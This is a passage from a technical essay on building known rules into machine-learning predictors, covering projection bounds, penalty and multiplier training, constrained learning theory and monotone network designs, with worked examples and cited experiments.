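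Sorting the four measurements into the required decreasing order gives 10, 8, 7, 4. If those are the true values, sorting removes all the error and projection leaves an error of 0.5. If the true values are 10, 7.5, 7.5, 4, projection removes all the error and sorting leaves 0.5. In general, sorting works better where the true function is steep, and projection, which averages the out-of-order values, works better where it is flat.

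The theorem gives equal weight to every part of the interval. Suppose instead that there are two inputs, and 90 percent of cases have the first. The true values are 0.9 and 1. Estimates of 1 and 0 have a mean squared error of 0.109. Sorting the estimates into increasing order raises the error to 0.729, because the estimate of 0 moves to the more common input. A projection that uses the 90 and 10 percent weights gives 0.9 at both inputs and lowers the error to 0.001.

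The size of the improvement depends mostly on how bad the original estimate was. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated data modelled on the heights of 533 American males aged 2 to 20. Sorting cut the root mean squared error of three common curve-fitting methods by 2 to 7 percent. It cut the error of a fourth, which uses sine and cosine waves and fits growth curves badly, by 65 percent.

The improvement also shrinks with more data. In *Shape-Enforcing Operators for Generic Point and Interval Estimators of Functions*, Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2018) simulated the heights of Indian children under five, using a true curve that rises with age at a slowing rate. With 500 children, enforcing both properties reduced the largest error at any age from 7.28 to 4.59 centimetres, or 37 percent. With 37,623 children, the reduction was 14 percent. Enforcing monotonicity alone reduced the error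 by 30 percent in the smaller sample and 3 percent in the larger one.

### Bayesian networks and overfitting

Wittig and Jameson (2000), in *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge in the Learning of Conditional Probabilities of Bayesian Networks*, tested true rules on a different kind of predictor, the Bayesian network. It links variables by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Their first network describes a person following spoken instructions from a computer. The person's cognitive load is a variable in the network but never appears in the data. One of the rules is that a higher load never makes an error less likely.

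Wittig and Jameson wrote two networks that obeyed their rules and generated 1,000 training cases from one and 200 from the other. They then learned each network's tables from ten random starting points, with and without a penalty for breaking the rules, and stopped after 100 rounds of training. They measured fit by the probability that the learned network assigned to new test cases. The projection theorem concerns squared error, so it does not cover this experiment.

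The penalty reduced violations almost to zero, while every network learned without it broke the rules substantially. The constrained version came closer to the original network's fit on the test data in 8 of 10 runs for the first network and all 10 for the second. The average gap was 9 percent smaller for the first and 57 percent smaller for the second, which had less training data.

For roughly the first ten rounds, the unconstrained networks usually fitted the test data better, because constrained training was still using part of each round to remove violations. The constrained networks' advantage appeared only later, as the unconstrained networks increasingly fitted the noise in their training data. In the typical runs that Wittig and Jameson plotted, the best time to stop was between the fifth and tenth rounds, with or without constraints. In the plotted run of the second network, stopping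 unconstrained training at exactly the right round would have given the best fit of all.

The constraints therefore mainly protected against training for too long. A developer could get some of the same protection by holding back some data and stopping when the fit to that data gets worse, though with only 200 cases this would leave little for training. Wittig and Jameson did not compare the two approaches. They also ensured that the rules were true, because they wrote the networks that generated the data.

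### Rules that are false of the world

If the truth lies outside a convex set C, the projection can be worse than the original estimate, but there is a limit to the damage. Ehrhardt and Zinihi prove that

‖p − f₀‖ ≤ ‖f − f₀‖ + dist(f₀, C)

where dist(f₀, C) is the distance from the truth to the nearest function that obeys the rule. The four-point example reaches this limit when the truth is 10, 7, 8, 4.

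More data do not remove the extra error caused by a false constraint. According to *Sharp oracle inequalities for Least Squares estimators in shape restricted regression* (2015), a least-squares fit under a false monotonicity rule approaches the monotone sequence closest to the truth as data accumulate, rather than the truth itself. An unconstrained fit can keep improving, so a slightly false rule may improve accuracy when data are scarce but reduce it when they are plentiful.

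For example, suppose a treatment has a true average effect of −0.1, but a constraint requires the estimate to be at least 0. Each observation has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The unconstrained estimate is the mean of the observations, and the constrained estimate replaces a negative mean with 0. With one observation, the constraint reduces the expected squared error from 1 to about 0.51. With 10,000 observations, the constrained estimate is almost always 0, so the constraint raises the expected squared error from 0.0001 to about 0.01, a hundredfold increase.

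A causally correct rule can also fail to hold in the data. For the earlier patient, who takes insulin in proportion to unrecorded meals, average glucose in the records rises by 10 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. If predicted glucose must never rise with the dose, the closest fit is a constant. If the doses have a standard deviation of 2 units, the rule adds 10² · 2² = 400 to the mean squared error, which raises an RMSE of 30 mg/dL to 36. This larger error on the records is not a reason to drop the rule if the forecasts will be used to choose doses, although a constant forecast doesn't help choose a dose either.

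In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much accuracy predictors of loan default lose when they must obey true or false rules. The predictors were ensembles of decision trees, with rules such as "more missed payments never lower the risk". Koklev also trained versions with every rule reversed. The table gives the percentage fall in AUC for predictors trained with the XGBoost library. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

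| Dataset | Training records | Features with a rule | Loss with intended rules | Loss with reversed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | about 4% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

On the two largest datasets, the intended rules reduced accuracy by almost nothing, while the reversed rules reduced it a great deal. The German results are too uncertain to distinguish either loss from zero. With two other libraries, a few of the intended rules seemed to improve the AUC, but never by more than the margin of error.

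The Polish data on company failures are harder to explain. The intended rules also raised the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities by 12.7 percent there, although they followed established ideas about which financial ratios signal trouble. Koklev suggests that 41 rules may restrict a predictor too much when it is trained on only a few thousand records. But reversing all the rules increased the error by only about 1.6 times as much, so some of the intended directions may not match the data. A third possibility is that the software, which enforces monotonicity through local restrictions on each tree, excludes useful monotone functions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

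### Rules that are not convex

Some rules fail the convexity condition even when they are true. The ACAS Xu rule for an aircraft directly ahead requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score. With only three advisories (clear, left and right), scores of 1, 0, 4 and 1, 4, 0 both obey the rule, but their average of 1, 2, 2 gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. Local robustness with a fixed correct class is convex, because the score for that class must beat each of the others separately, but training for it can still lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

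If the set of permitted outputs is not convex, projecting an estimate onto it can increase the error, even when the correct output is in the set. Suppose a robot must pass a post at least 1 metre to the left (−1 or less) or to the right (1 or more). If the correct output is 1 and the estimate is −0.2, the nearest permitted output is −1, and the error grows from 1.2 to 2 metres. The proof fails here because the points between −1 and 1 are not allowed. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) likewise distinguishes the fact that the fit is at least as close to the data as any other permitted point, which holds for every set, from the stronger inequality behind the theorem, which needs convexity.

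Projecting f onto the permitted set can at most double its error, measured as distance from the truth. The truth is itself permitted, so the projection p is at least as close to f as the truth is, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality.

### True rules and predictors that are too simple

The projection theorem also requires that the permitted functions include the truth. A method that can produce only simple functions may not meet this condition, even if the rule is true. Suppose the true outcomes at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 0 and 3, and outcomes are never negative. The best straight line predicts −0.5, 1 and 2.5, with a total squared error of 1.5. The best line that is never negative on this range predicts 0, 1.2 and 2.4, with an error of 1.8. Replacing the first line's negative prediction with 0 reduces its error to 1.25. This correction projects the line onto the set of all non-negative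 functions, which includes the truth.

In *Examining the Impact of Local Condition Violations on Energy Computations in DFT* (2024), Khanna, Kanungo and colleagues fitted straight lines to three invented datasets. Requiring the line to be non-negative reduced the average error on one dataset, made no difference on another and increased it slightly on the third. They used these examples to make sense of puzzling results from chemistry.

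Density functional theory (DFT) calculates the energy of a molecule from the density of its electrons. One part of the calculation, the exchange-correlation functional, has no known exact formula, but physicists have proved conditions that the exact functional must satisfy. For example, the correlation energy is never positive. Chemists use approximate functionals and fit the parameters of some to data, much as one trains a predictor.

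Khanna and colleagues measured how strongly six fitted functionals violated six such conditions in a range of molecules, and compared each molecule's violations with its error in energy. They found no relation for atomization energy, the energy needed to split a molecule into atoms. For total energy, the direction of the relation varied. With the functional BP86, differences in the violation of one condition accounted for up to 80 percent of the variation in error, and larger violations went with larger errors. With another functional, SOGGA11, and a different condition, the figure was 78 percent, but larger violations went with smaller errors.

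These correlations do not show what would happen if chemists enforced the conditions. Khanna and colleagues compared different molecules under the same functional, not the same functional fitted with and without a condition, and molecules differ in ways that could affect both violations and errors. They also checked local versions of the exact conditions that physicists proved. Satisfying a local version guarantees the exact condition, but a functional can violate the local version and still satisfy the exact one.

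Replacing a rule with a more convenient one can reduce accuracy, as Ehrhardt and Zinihi found when they trained models of a swinging pendulum. Because of friction, a real pendulum never gains energy. Their models use a linear formula to predict, at each time step, 20 quantities computed from the pendulum's angle and speed. To keep the training problem convex, they replaced the energy rule with a requirement that a weighted sum of squares never grow. This sum includes the physical energy and terms for the other quantities. The best linear model generally breaks the substitute rule, so the requirement generally excludes that model.

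In one noise-free test, the unconstrained model had a relative error of 0.048 over 50 time steps, compared with 0.18 to 0.31 for the constrained models. But over 1,500 steps, the unconstrained model's energy typically peaked at 54 times its starting value, while the constrained models' energy typically never exceeded its starting value. With less training data, 89 percent of the unconstrained simulations diverged completely.

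Ehrhardt and Zinihi recovered most of the lost accuracy by fitting the weights in the sum to the data. The error fell to 0.053, close to that of the unconstrained model, but the guarantee then applied to a fitted quantity that no longer represented the physical energy. In the worst simulation, the physical energy rose to about eight times its starting value.

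## Training with penalties and multipliers

Gradient descent lowers a loss but has no built-in way to enforce a constraint, so developers usually add the constraint violation, multiplied by a coefficient, to the training loss. Penalty methods keep the coefficient fixed, while multiplier methods raise it when the predictor violates the constraint and lower it when the predictor satisfies the constraint by a margin. Both work with almost any network, as long as the developer can compute how the violation changes with the network's parameters.

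Let w be the parameters and L(w) the average training loss. Let g(w) measure the violation, so that the predictor obeys the rule when g(w) ≤ 0. For the insulin rule, g could be the slope of the forecast with respect to the dose at one input. In practice, each input that the developer checks has its own g, but one is enough to explain the methods.

### Fixed penalties

Developers use three main forms of penalty, each with a fixed weight c:

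- weighted sum: L(w) + c · g(w)
- hinge penalty: L(w) + c · max(0, g(w))
- squared penalty: L(w) + (c/2) · max(0, g(w))²

Once a predictor satisfies the rule, the hinge and squared penalties are zero, but the weighted sum still rewards satisfying it by a wider margin.

Suppose a predictor outputs the same number w for every input, its loss is (w − 3)², and the rule is w ≤ 1. The best permitted value is 1, with a loss of 4. With weight c, the weighted sum is smallest at w = 3 − c/2, so a weight of 4 gives w = 1. A weight of 2 gives w = 2, which breaks the rule, and a weight of 8 gives w = −1, which satisfies the rule but has a loss of 16. The hinge penalty gives exactly 1 for every weight of 4 or more. The squared penalty gives w = (6 + c)/(2 + c), which is 1.67 for a weight of 4 and 1.04 for a weight of 98, and never reaches 1.

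*The Unified Separation Condition* (2026) attributes the difference to the slope of the penalty at the boundary. A squared penalty is flat there, so a tiny violation always lowers the loss by more than it raises the penalty. A hinge penalty rises immediately, so with a large enough finite weight it outweighs any reduction in the loss. According to *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026), the largest multiplier at the solution is a sufficient weight, which is 4 in the example.

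### Multipliers

The Lagrangian method replaces c with a multiplier λ and looks for

min over w of max over λ ≥ 0 of [L(w) + λ · g(w)]

If g(w) is positive, the inner maximum is infinite, because λ can grow without limit. If g(w) is zero or negative, the maximum is L(w), because the largest possible value of λ · g(w) is zero. The minimum over w is therefore the lowest loss of any predictor that obeys the rule.

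Training cannot compute the inner maximum at every step, so it alternates between two small updates. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, give them in this order:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + a · g(w))
2. w ← w − b · [∇L(w) + λ · ∇g(w)]

Here a and b are step sizes, and ∇ is the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. Each update increases the multiplier in proportion to the violation, then changes the parameters by an ordinary gradient step on the loss plus the weighted constraint.

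In the example, suppose that a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and that training starts at w = 3 with λ = 0. The first round raises λ to 1 and lowers w to 2.9. After ten rounds, λ is 5.4 and w is 0.91, slightly lower than necessary. Then λ starts to fall, w later climbs back, and their swings shrink until they settle at w = 1 and λ = 4.

The final multiplier, 4, also measures how fast the best loss falls when the limit is relaxed slightly. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 would lower the best loss from 4 to about 3.96, a drop of about 4 times the change in the limit.

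### Why convex problems have a right weight

A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper they revised in 2026, prove that a weighted sum with the right weight can solve any constrained problem in which L and g are convex and a multiplier exists. At the constrained minimum w\*, the multiplier λ\* satisfies

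∇L(w\*) + λ\* · ∇g(w\*) = 0

Now set c = λ\*. The weighted sum L + c · g is convex, because L and g are convex, and its gradient at w\* is zero. A convex function has its global minimum wherever its gradient is zero, so w\* minimises the weighted sum.

The proof doesn't provide a way to choose the weight in advance, because λ\* depends on the solution. Even with the right weight, the weighted sum may have other minima that break the rule. For example, if L is −w and the rule is w ≤ 1, the right weight is 1, but the weighted sum is then −1 for every w, so values of w above 1 also minimize it.

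For a neural network, L and g are usually not convex in the parameters. A point where the gradient of their weighted sum is zero may therefore be a maximum or a saddle point, and gradient descent will move away from it.

### The cosine example

Ramirez and colleagues show how badly this can go with the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. On this interval sin x rises, so the constraint allows x from 0 to arcsin ε, and cos x falls, so the best allowed value is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5 that is π/6, where cos x is 0.866.

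The weighted sum is cos x + c · sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c · sin x, is never positive on the interval, so the curve bends downwards and its minimum is at an end. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any weight below 1 therefore gives π/2, which breaks the rule as badly as possible, and any weight above 1 gives 0, which obeys the rule but has the worst possible objective. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives arcsin ε.

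The multiplier at the solution is ε/√(1 − ε²), or 0.577 for ε = 0.5. With that weight, π/6 is the maximum of the weighted sum rather than its minimum. Ordinary multiplier updates also fail, because for any fixed λ the gradient steps move x towards an end of the interval. The multiplier changes too late to prevent this, so x keeps oscillating around the solution.

### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a squared term. Wherever λ + c · g(w) is at least zero, the objective is

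L(w) + λ · g(w) + (c/2) · g(w)²

and elsewhere it is L(w) − λ²/(2c), so a rule that holds with plenty of room has no effect on the parameters. The gradient step for w is the same as before, except that max(0, λ + c · g(w)) takes the place of λ. The weight on the constraint thus reacts to the current violation at once, while λ adjusts more slowly, and this damps the swings.

The squared term also adds positive curvature at the solution. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, the ordinary Lagrangian has a second derivative of −1.155 at π/6. The squared term adds 0.75c, so π/6 becomes a local minimum once c exceeds 1.54. For ε = 0.8, c must exceed 4.63.

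Ramirez and colleagues tested eight values of ε from 0.1 to 0.8 and recovered arcsin ε to three significant digits each time. They label the results as the augmented Lagrangian method, but their runs used a closely related method, a PI controller, which keeps the ordinary Lagrangian and adds to each multiplier update a term proportional to the latest change in the violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints the two methods produce identical parameters at every step, given matching settings. For inequalities such as sin x ≤ ε, they prove only that both methods settle at the same solutions if they start close enough and training takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates.

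A larger c makes more solutions reachable and reduces the swings, but it makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that the objective becomes much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows training. The smallest sufficient c depends on the solution, so developers still have to tune it.

The example rules out weighted sums, but not all fixed penalties. With a hinge penalty, the objective is cos x + c · max(0, sin x − ε). For ε = 0.5, it equals 0.866 at π/6 and c/2 at π/2, so π/6 is the global minimum when c is above 1.73 and only a local minimum when c is between 0.577 and 1.73. Gradient descent can still miss π/6, because π/2 remains a local minimum at every weight. With c = 2, it ends at π/2 from any starting point above about 1.11. The augmented Lagrangian method also cannot leave π/2 if it is exactly there, because sin x is flat at that point and no multiplier changes the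 gradient.

### The dispute over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In addition to the failure on non-convex problems, they object that the penalty weight sets a trade-off instead of a limit, so finding a suitable weight takes repeated training runs. They also warn that a developer who tunes a trade-off can quietly relax the requirement.

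The goal of one experiment was to keep about half of a small image classifier's connections. It took seven training runs to find a penalty weight that left 50.5 percent. Training accuracy was between 99.96 and 100 percent in all seven, so a badly chosen weight wasted training time but barely reduced training accuracy.

In another experiment, a linear classifier had to put at least 70 percent of its examples in class 0, although only half belonged there. The best possible accuracy under this rule is 80 percent. Of 19 penalty weights between 0.0001 and 100, only one put a share between roughly 50 and 100 percent in class 0. That share was 76 percent, with an accuracy of 74 percent. Training with multipliers used the same 19 values as step sizes, and 15 of them put 69.75 or 70 percent in class 0, with an accuracy of about 80 percent.

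This comparison favours multipliers more than it should. The penalty was a weighted sum, which kept rewarding the classifier for choosing class 0 even after the share of class 0 had passed 70 percent. A hinge penalty would have stopped there. The multiplier updates also used the actual share of class 0, while the penalty used a smooth substitute. The experiment still shows that a step size is easier to choose than the weight of a weighted sum.

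The multipliers raised the median training time from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2 percent) in the classification task and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6 percent) in the image task. Each task had one constraint. A rule about many inputs lengthens training more under either method, because training has to evaluate the rule at all of them. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon, 2026), training took 23 seconds without any rule. Checking a slope at 200 points in every step raised that to 32 seconds with a penalty and 29 with multipliers.

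Ramirez and colleagues concede that fixed penalties need no change to standard training software, that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result, and that a penalty better describes a preference with no clear threshold, such as keeping a network's parameters small. They also acknowledge that constrained training can be unstable and adds its own settings, and that a predictor that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. They reply that these are reasons to improve constrained methods, since a penalty does not make a requirement generalise any better. They also recommend using special structure where it exists, such as a projection that is quick to compute or a network design that enforces the rule.

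An older experiment had less one-sided results. Fioretto, Mak and colleagues (2020), in *A Lagrangian Dual Framework for Deep Neural Networks with Constraints*, trained networks to predict how much error a program makes when it saves energy by computing with fewer bits. The constraint was that using more bits should never increase the predicted error. They compared training with no constraint, with a hinge penalty of weight 1, and with multipliers.

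| Training examples | Error, no constraint | Violations | Error, fixed weight | Violations | Error, multipliers | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.199 | 1,136 | 0.219 | 301 | 0.198 | 665 |
| 250 | 0.199 | 637 | 0.255 | 65 | 0.198 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 0.146 | 233 | 0.208 | 31 | 0.146 | 66 |

The fixed weight left about half as many violations as the multipliers, but raised the prediction error by 10 to 42 percent. The multipliers reduced violations without raising the error. In this version a multiplier can only rise, and the step size was 0.0001, so the multipliers may still have been small when training stopped. Fioretto and colleagues tried only one fixed weight, so a smaller one might have done as well as the multipliers.

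### What constrained learning theory bounds

Even a perfect optimiser works from only a sample of the data. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, study how well constraints that hold on a sample also hold on new data. They consider average constraints, which limit the expected value of some quantity, such as the amount of violation. They also consider pointwise constraints, which limit the quantity at every input except for a set with probability zero.

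Suppose a developer finds the predictor with the lowest training loss among all those that meet the constraints on the sample. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

- its expected loss is at most ε above the lowest possible under the constraints,
- it exceeds the limit of each average constraint by at most ε, and
- it satisfies each pointwise constraint on a set of inputs with probability at least 1 − ε.

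The number of examples needed is a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of predictors is. The theorem assumes that d is finite, that the losses are bounded, and that the examples come from the same distributions as the new data. The same formula applies to learning without constraints, so constraints do not make the statistical problem harder in this sense. The numbers can still be large: for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 10 million, before multiplying by the constant.

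This theorem assumes a solution to the constrained training problem, which is hard to find for a neural network. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore prove a second result for training with multipliers. It requires losses that are convex in the prediction, such as squared error, but not necessarily in the parameters. The network must also be able to approximate every function in some convex class to within ν at every input, and some setting of its parameters must satisfy all the constraints with a margin.

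Under these conditions the constraints carry over as before, but the expected loss can be higher by a further

(1 + Λ) · M · ν

where Λ is the sum of the multipliers for slightly tightened constraints and M limits how fast the losses change with the prediction. A more flexible network has a smaller ν, so its training problem behaves more like a convex one. Strict rules have large multipliers and make the extra term bigger. The cosine example fails the conditions because its possible outcomes, the pairs (cos x, sin x), lie on a curve that does not contain the averages of its own points.

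The algorithm that Chamon and Ribeiro analyse nearly minimises the Lagrangian over all parameters before each multiplier update. This is too slow for most networks, so in their experiments they updated the multipliers once per pass over the data. They acknowledge that their convergence guarantee no longer applies in that case.

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, prove a similar result for the augmented Lagrangian, for average constraints only. Let ζ be the largest gap between an average on the sample and the true average, over all the losses and all parameter settings. With high probability, the solution exceeds each limit by at most ζ, and its expected loss is within

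(2 + Λ) · ζ + A · m · ζ²

of the optimum. Here Λ again measures the size of the multipliers, A is the weight of the squared term and m is the number of constraints. Everything in this bound shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the term with ν in Chamon and Ribeiro's bound does not.

Part of this improvement comes from a different benchmark. Chamon and Ribeiro compare the network with the best permitted function in a broad class, while Boero and colleagues compare it with the best permitted network of the same design. The bound from Boero and colleagues therefore leaves out the accuracy lost because the design cannot represent the best function. They do not need convex losses, but they assume that the losses are smooth and that the solution satisfies conditions on first and second derivatives, which are hard to check for a real network. They also assume that training finds the global minimum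 of the augmented Lagrangian.

### Averages and single points

A predictor can make a severe error on a rare input and still satisfy an average constraint, just as it can still have a low average loss. If predictions may exceed a limit by 0.001 on average, a predictor can exceed it by 1 on one input in a thousand.

Requiring the average of max(0, g) to be zero would close this gap, because an average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if almost all of them are zero. But Chamon and Ribeiro's theorem for multipliers requires a predictor that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, and none can, because the average is never below zero. The constraint also violates the derivative conditions of Boero and colleagues, because the average is at its minimum wherever the rule holds.

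A pointwise constraint is stricter, but after training on a sample it still holds only on a set of inputs with probability 1 − ε. The delivery vehicle that commands full speed between 7.300 and 7.301 metres would still satisfy this guarantee for any ε above 1 in 100,000. Training uses a separate multiplier for each example, and large multipliers identify the examples where the rule is hardest to meet.

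Chamon and Ribeiro tried this on census data, with a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, changing the recorded gender changed the prediction for about 8 percent of the people in the test set. A pointwise constraint on the difference between the two predictions reduced this to below 1 percent. Boero and colleagues instead constrained the average difference, in a network that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. After training with the augmented Lagrangian, changing the recorded gender still changed 1.5 percent of the predictions. The theory did not guarantee zero changes in either case. The datasets and methods differ, so the two results do not show which kind of constraint works better.

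### Rules enforced at sampled inputs

Training with a penalty or a multiplier corrects violations only at the inputs where it evaluates g. Wiedemann and colleagues measured what happens at other inputs by fitting a curve to 100 noisy observations and requiring that it never fall. The true curve fell slightly in the middle, so the data conflicted with this requirement. They enforced a non-negative slope at 200 points during training, then checked the slope at 10,000. Of 100 runs with each method, 73 with the augmented Lagrangian had no violations, compared with 2 with a hinge penalty and 2 with ordinary multipliers. The slope was negative at only 0.6 percent of the points on average with the penalty and 2 percent with ordinary multipliers.

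Some violations appear because a hinge penalty has no gradient where the rule holds. The next step to fit the data can push the slope below zero again, and the penalty acts only after that happens. The same can happen when a multiplier has fallen to zero. In a separate task with no data to fit, penalty training met the rule after about 2,000 steps and continued to meet it, which supports this explanation.

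Other violations occur between the training points. When Wiedemann and colleagues used a more flexible network, the penalty fell to zero at all 200 points while the slope was still negative between them. Adding points helps, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with ten values per input has 100 points for two inputs and 10 billion for ten.

Wiedemann and colleagues propose training a second network, whose output can never be negative, as a target for the slope. This removed all measured violations in the 100 runs. In a harder test, which required functions of four or five inputs to be convex, every run still had violations. They do not claim to have proved that even the successful runs obey the rule, and they recommend using a network design that guarantees the rule whenever such a design exists.

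## Building the constraint into the predictor

A network trained with penalties or multipliers can still violate a rule at inputs that training never checked. Developers can prevent this by choosing a form of predictor that satisfies the rule for all parameter values. Gradient descent can then change the parameters freely. To guarantee monotonicity, developers usually restrict the signs of the network's weights. To limit the outputs, they add a final layer that corrects each one, much as a mask on a language model's next word removes forbidden choices.

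### The weight-sign theorem

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function σ. The most common activation function is ReLU, which is max(0, z). Like most others, it is increasing, meaning that it never falls as z rises. A path from an input to the output passes through one unit in each layer.

In a neural network whose activation functions are all increasing, raising input xᵢ with the other inputs fixed never lowers the output if the product of the weights along every path from xᵢ to the output is zero or positive. It never raises the output if every product is zero or negative.

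To prove this, raise xᵢ by some amount d. Let Δzⱼ be the resulting change in the weighted sum of unit j, and Δhⱼ the change in its output. Define sⱼ as Δhⱼ/Δzⱼ, or as 0 if Δzⱼ is 0. Since σ is increasing, sⱼ is never negative, and

Δhⱼ = sⱼ · Δzⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ wⱼₖ · Δhₖ

where the sum runs over the units k that feed into j. Substituting the same formula for each Δhₖ, layer by layer back to the inputs, gives

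change in output = d · Σ (product of the weights on the path) · (product of the s values on the path)

where the sum now runs over the paths from xᵢ, because the other inputs have not changed. Each term has the same sign as its product of weights, or is zero, which proves the theorem. The proof uses no derivatives, so it also covers ReLU, which has a kink at zero, and step functions.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The network 2 · max(0, x) − max(0, x) never decreases as x increases, although the weights along one of its paths multiply to −1.

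In the simplest design, the weights from xᵢ and all the weights in later layers are zero or positive. Inputs without a rule can have first-layer weights of either sign, and an input that must never raise the output has negative ones. Kushner and colleagues' sign-constrained glucose network used the same principle. Developers train these networks with ordinary gradient descent by replacing each restricted weight with the absolute value or the square of a free parameter (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). A prediction takes no longer than in an ordinary network of the same size.

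### Functions that non-negative weights exclude

A network with ReLU activations and non-negative weights can produce only convex functions. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is an increasing convex function of a convex function. Each layer's outputs are therefore convex functions of the network's input.

Many monotone relationships flatten out instead. Suppose an effect grows with the dose x up to 1 and then stays constant, so that it equals min(x, 1) for doses between 0 and 2. A convex function g satisfies g(1) ≤ (g(0) + g(2))/2. If g is within e of the true effect everywhere, then

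1 − e ≤ g(1) ≤ ((0 + e) + (1 + e))/2 = 0.5 + e

so e is at least 0.25. A larger network doesn't help. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves that some monotone functions are out of reach for these networks at any size and depth. The true effect obeys the rule, so this loss is entirely a cost of the method.

Older designs used bounded activation functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. With step functions, four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function, according to *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, while an unrestricted network needs only two. But bounded functions are almost flat for most inputs, which slows gradient descent. Because their outputs are bounded, the network also cannot continue a trend beyond the data.

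Runje and Shankaranarayana proposed a mixture in 2023, which *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises. Some units use a convex function such as ReLU, some use its reflection −σ(−z), which is concave, and some use a bounded function made from the two. Sartor and colleagues prove that the bounded units are unnecessary. Four layers suffice if ReLU alternates with its reflection, which is min(0, z). In the dose example, two units are enough:

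max(0, min(0, x − 1) + 1) = min(x, 1) for every x ≥ 0

For a general set of monotone data, their proof constructs a staircase function. Units in the first layer separate pairs of data points, and the next two layers combine their outputs into steps. Each step is on at exactly those data points whose correct value reaches a certain level. The last layer adds up the steps, whose heights are all non-negative.

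Making all the weights negative or zero has the same effect as alternating the activation functions. For example, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) also equals min(x, 1). The single path from input to output has two weights of −1, whose product is 1, so the theorem applies. So a four-layer ReLU network with non-positive weights can approximate every monotone function, while one with non-negative weights can produce only the convex ones.

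Sign restrictions make training sensitive to the starting weights, because whole layers may begin with outputs of zero. Sartor and colleagues therefore propose a layer with weights of either sign:

W⁺ · σ(x) + W⁻ · σ(−x) + b

Here W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The second term is increasing because it multiplies a decreasing function by negative weights. The layer needs an extra matrix multiplication, but this did not noticeably slow the networks tested.

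*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) instead limits how fast a network's output can change. If the output g(x) changes by at most λ per unit change in xᵢ, then g(x) + λ · xᵢ never falls as xᵢ rises.

### The accuracy of monotone networks

Sartor and colleagues compared monotone designs on five datasets. On AutoMPG, where 3 of 7 features have a monotone rule, the mean squared error was 10.31 for non-negative weights with sigmoids, 8.37 for Runje and Shankaranarayana's mixture, 7.58 for the network with limited slopes, and 7.34 for the new layer. On a loan dataset, the same four designs were between 65.2 and 65.4 percent accurate. The choice of design can therefore matter a lot, but the comparison included no unconstrained network, so it does not show how monotonicity itself affects accuracy.

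*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) compares a monotone recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, with two unconstrained ones. In five settings, its AUC differed from that of the better unconstrained network by between −0.0004 and +0.0023. A simpler monotone model, which used fixed summaries of the sequence, had an AUC of 0.8120 in one setting, compared with 0.8397 for the monotone recurrent network. The fixed summaries probably explain this gap, since both models were monotone.

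A small loss of accuracy may also mean that the constrained features hardly matter. A predictor that ignores a feature cannot break a monotonicity rule about it, so the best constrained predictor loses no more accuracy than leaving out the constrained features would. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) calls the loss from leaving them out the ablation gap, and argues that published accuracy penalties mean little without it. In one of Sartor and colleagues' datasets, only 8 of 280 features had a rule, so even a badly restricted network might have predicted well.

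A constrained predictor may also need a larger network to perform as well as an unconstrained one. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) studies networks that learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. On four datasets, the unconstrained version performed between a monotone version with the same number of features and one with twice as many.

### Correcting an output under one linear rule

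Suppose a predictor outputs numbers y = (y₁, …, yₙ) that must satisfy a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ ≤ b, where the coefficients aᵢ and the bound b may depend on the input. A correction layer replaces y with the closest y′ that satisfies this inequality.

If y already obeys the rule, then y′ = y. Otherwise, write y′ = y − t·a + v, where v is perpendicular to a. Then a · y′ = a · y − t‖a‖², so the rule requires

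t ≥ (a · y − b)/‖a‖²

The squared distance from y to y′ is t²‖a‖² + ‖v‖². It is smallest when v is zero and t is as small as the rule allows. One formula covers both cases:

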